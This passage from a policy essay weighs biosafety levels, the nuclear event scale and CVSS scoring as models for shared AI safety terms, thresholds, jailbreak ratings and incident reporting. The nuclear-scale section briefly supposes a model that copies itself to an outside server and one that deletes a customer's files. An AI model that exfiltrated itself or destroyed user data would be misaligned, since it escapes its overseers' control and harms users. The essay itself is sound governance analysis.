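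Common terms may also suit large incumbents, which can more easily pay for the tests. California's recommended baseline would apply to all AI companies, including small ones. The state could limit the expensive duties to the most capable models, so that a start-up with a modest model would use the common terms but not run the laboratory trial. That would solve most of the problem, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would still face the full cost unless a public institute ran the most expensive tests for everyone.

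### Biosafety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, each of which comes with a set of safeguards. American guidance has defined four biosafety levels since the 1980s. At level 1, staff handle harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. Someone who hears that a laboratory is at level 4 knows a good deal about its protections without reading its safety manual.

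A biosafety level describes the laboratory, while microbes are classified separately into four risk groups. The right laboratory depends on the work as well as on the organism. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American guidance allowed routine tests of patient samples at level 2 but called for level 3 to grow the virus. Many people nevertheless assumed that the level had to match the risk group. In 2020 the World Health Organization moved away from the four levels in its laboratory manual and based the requirements on an assessment of the particular work.

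Anthropic's term "AI Safety Level" was similarly ambiguous until the company limited it to safeguards. A common scale for AI should give models and safeguards different names from the start.

The analogy with AI fails in two ways. A virus has much the same properties in every laboratory, whereas a model can do more when someone gives it better tools or more computing power. Biosafety measures also mainly prevent accidents, while AI safeguards have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them as well, and can stop working once someone publishes a way around them. A fixed list of safeguards for each level would therefore go out of date much faster for AI than for microbes.

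### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which dates from 1990, rates events from 1 to 7. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is rated 5, while Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7. The scale lets people with no knowledge of reactors see that a level 2 event in the news is far less severe than Chernobyl.

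Fukushima also exposed the scale's weaknesses. The country where an event happens assigns the rating, and Japan's regulators first put the accident at level 4. While that rating stood, the head of France's nuclear safety authority publicly put the accident at 5 or 6. Japan's regulators raised their rating to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the earthquake. The scale has no level above 7, so Fukushima has the same rating as Chernobyl, although Japan's regulators estimated at the time that it had released about a tenth as much radioactive material. OpenAI's framework likewise has no level above Critical.

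An AI company that rated its own incidents would have the same reasons as a government to give them low ratings at first. A common scale could reduce the damage by requiring a provisional rating within a few days and a final one later, and by letting an outside body change either. The International Atomic Energy Agency also warns against using its scale to compare the safety of countries or plants, partly because they don't all report minor events the same way. That supports the earlier objection to ranking AI companies by how many incidents they report.

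Nuclear regulators can measure radiation in units that experts agree on, even when they dispute how much material escaped. AI incidents have no such unit, so nobody can say whether a model that copies itself to an outside server and does no damage is ten times worse than one that deletes a customer's files. An AI scale could compare actual harm, such as deaths or financial losses, fairly well, but near misses would be much harder to compare.

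### How consistently people rate software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, is the most relevant precedent, because the Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating for jailbreaks resembles it. In version 3.1, someone rating a software flaw answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more is Critical. CVSS has common words, written definitions and a common formula, and researchers have tested whether its users reach the same results.

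Allodi and colleagues (2020) gave 19 professionals and 54 students the same introductory seminar on CVSS, then 90 minutes to rate 30 flaws from short descriptions. The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of the specialists who maintain the system. On some questions, between 30% and 60% of the answers were wrong, depending on the group. Most errors were small, such as "low" instead of "none", and the overall scores were only slightly off. People can therefore roughly agree on an overall score even when they disagree about its components.

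The participants in that experiment were new to CVSS, but experienced users disagree too. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of six and a half years, although few had taken the official course. Each rated four flaws. One was a common type in which an attacker plants malicious code on a web page. Asked whether the victim has to do anything for the attack to work, 58% said yes, which matches the official examples, because the victim has to visit the page. On whether the damage could spread beyond the faulty component, the raters split about 60 to 40 for all five flaws the researchers analysed.

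Nine months later, 59 of the same people re-rated two flaws each. They chose a different severity level in 51 of 118 ratings (43%), and 68% of the participants changed at least one rating. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose questions and flaws that experts had found difficult, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary flaws. Still, the flaws were of common types, and they had not changed between the two ratings. One participant in the main survey also admitted to picking an answer arbitrarily to get a low score, a small example of the gaming that critics of precise thresholds expect.

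Published scores differ as well. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares the scores in the American government's vulnerability database with those from the organisations that register flaws, many of which make the affected software. Of 43,997 flaws that both had rated, 26,931 (61%) had different scores.

Some of these differences are justified, since a company that ships a program with extra protections switched on can fairly give a flaw a lower score. Others may follow incentives, since researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws have a reason to emphasise the damage. Neither explanation fits Microsoft's results very well. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, type and product, and in 75 of them the company had not given every flaw the same rating. They also found that agreement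 has improved since 2025, when the industry changed how it reports flaws.

In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while rating did better. About 30% had never read them. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which 389 people recruited online improved with practice, but software that highlighted keywords did not consistently improve their accuracy. A common AI rating should therefore come with a short document of worked examples of the difficult cases, which raters keep open while they work.

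Even if everyone agreed on a score, it would not be useful for every purpose. Dark Reading's *Vulnerability Severity Scores Make For Poor Patching Priority, Researchers Find* reports early evidence that a flaw's score does not necessarily match whether attackers are using it. A jailbreak rating could have the same limitation, since everyone could agree that a jailbreak is severe even if nobody is using it. Most of the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed still considered CVSS useful, often because it lets them quickly tell customers how serious a problem is.

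AI ratings could be more or less consistent than CVSS ratings. The median CVSS rating in the survey took five minutes, while an AI company can spend weeks on one model and has full access to it, which should make its raters more consistent. But software analysts can compare their answers with an official set of examples, and AI companies have nothing similar for their thresholds. A major product launch may also depend on an AI company's rating, which is rarely true of the rating for a single software flaw.

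The Forum could find out how much this matters before companies adopt its jailbreak rating. It could give the same twenty jailbreaks to raters at several companies and at a government institute, and publish how often they chose the same level. If they agreed only 60% of the time, readers would know that a difference of one level means little.

### What to share now

Most of the terms needed for a common vocabulary already exist. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common understanding of the types of test as a first step, and companies could take the same step for thresholds and safeguards with very little effort. The main danger is false confidence that companies mean the same thing by a common word, so a company that uses one should give its own definition beside it until there is a common definition.

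Definitions need more care. For thresholds, companies could agree on a template with the four parts described earlier (person, task, amount of help and baseline) before they agree on its contents. Readers could then see when two companies disagree about the baseline, and companies could keep experimenting with what goes in each part. For severe harm, it is simplest to use the state laws' line as a reference point.

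Shared measurements make sense only where different testers get similar results at a reasonable cost. Cyber tests come closest to meeting this standard, because government institutes already run them on several companies' models under the same conditions. Biology tests are much further from it, because the trials are slow and their results have been ambiguous.

| | Share the word now? | Share the definition now? | Share the measurement now? |
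|---|---|---|---|
| Risk labels | Yes. It costs little and helps readers find the passages to compare. | Yes for weapons and cyber. For AI research and autonomy, companies should first separate abilities, faults and outcomes. | Not applicable. A label only names the subject. |
| Harm definitions | Only with a figure or a source beside it, because "catastrophic" already has several meanings. | Yes, as a reference point. Companies can state their own lines as multiples of it. | Only for harm that has already happened. Forecasts are still too uncertain. |
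| Test reporting | Yes. The Forum's names for kinds of test are a good start. | Yes. Companies can report the same details about very different tests. | Yes for cyber, with the same token budget and scoring rule. Not yet for biology. |
| Thresholds | Yes, with separate names for the ability threshold and the release threshold. | Yes for the four-part template, but not yet for what each company writes in it. | Yes for cyber, on a harder test than the 32-step attack and with an expiry date. For AI research, companies can publish the pace of progress without a common limit. Not yet for biology. |
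| Safeguards | Yes, by purpose, and with different names for a model's ability and its protection. | Yes for the claim that the safeguards have to support. No for a fixed list of controls, which would go out of date and discourage better ones. | Not yet. Outside testers could start by trying the same attacks on several companies' models. |
| Incidents | Yes. Researchers can't pool reports that they can't find. | Yes for the basic facts: what the model did, what access it had and what harm followed. | Not until a trial shows that different raters give the same incident similar severity levels. |
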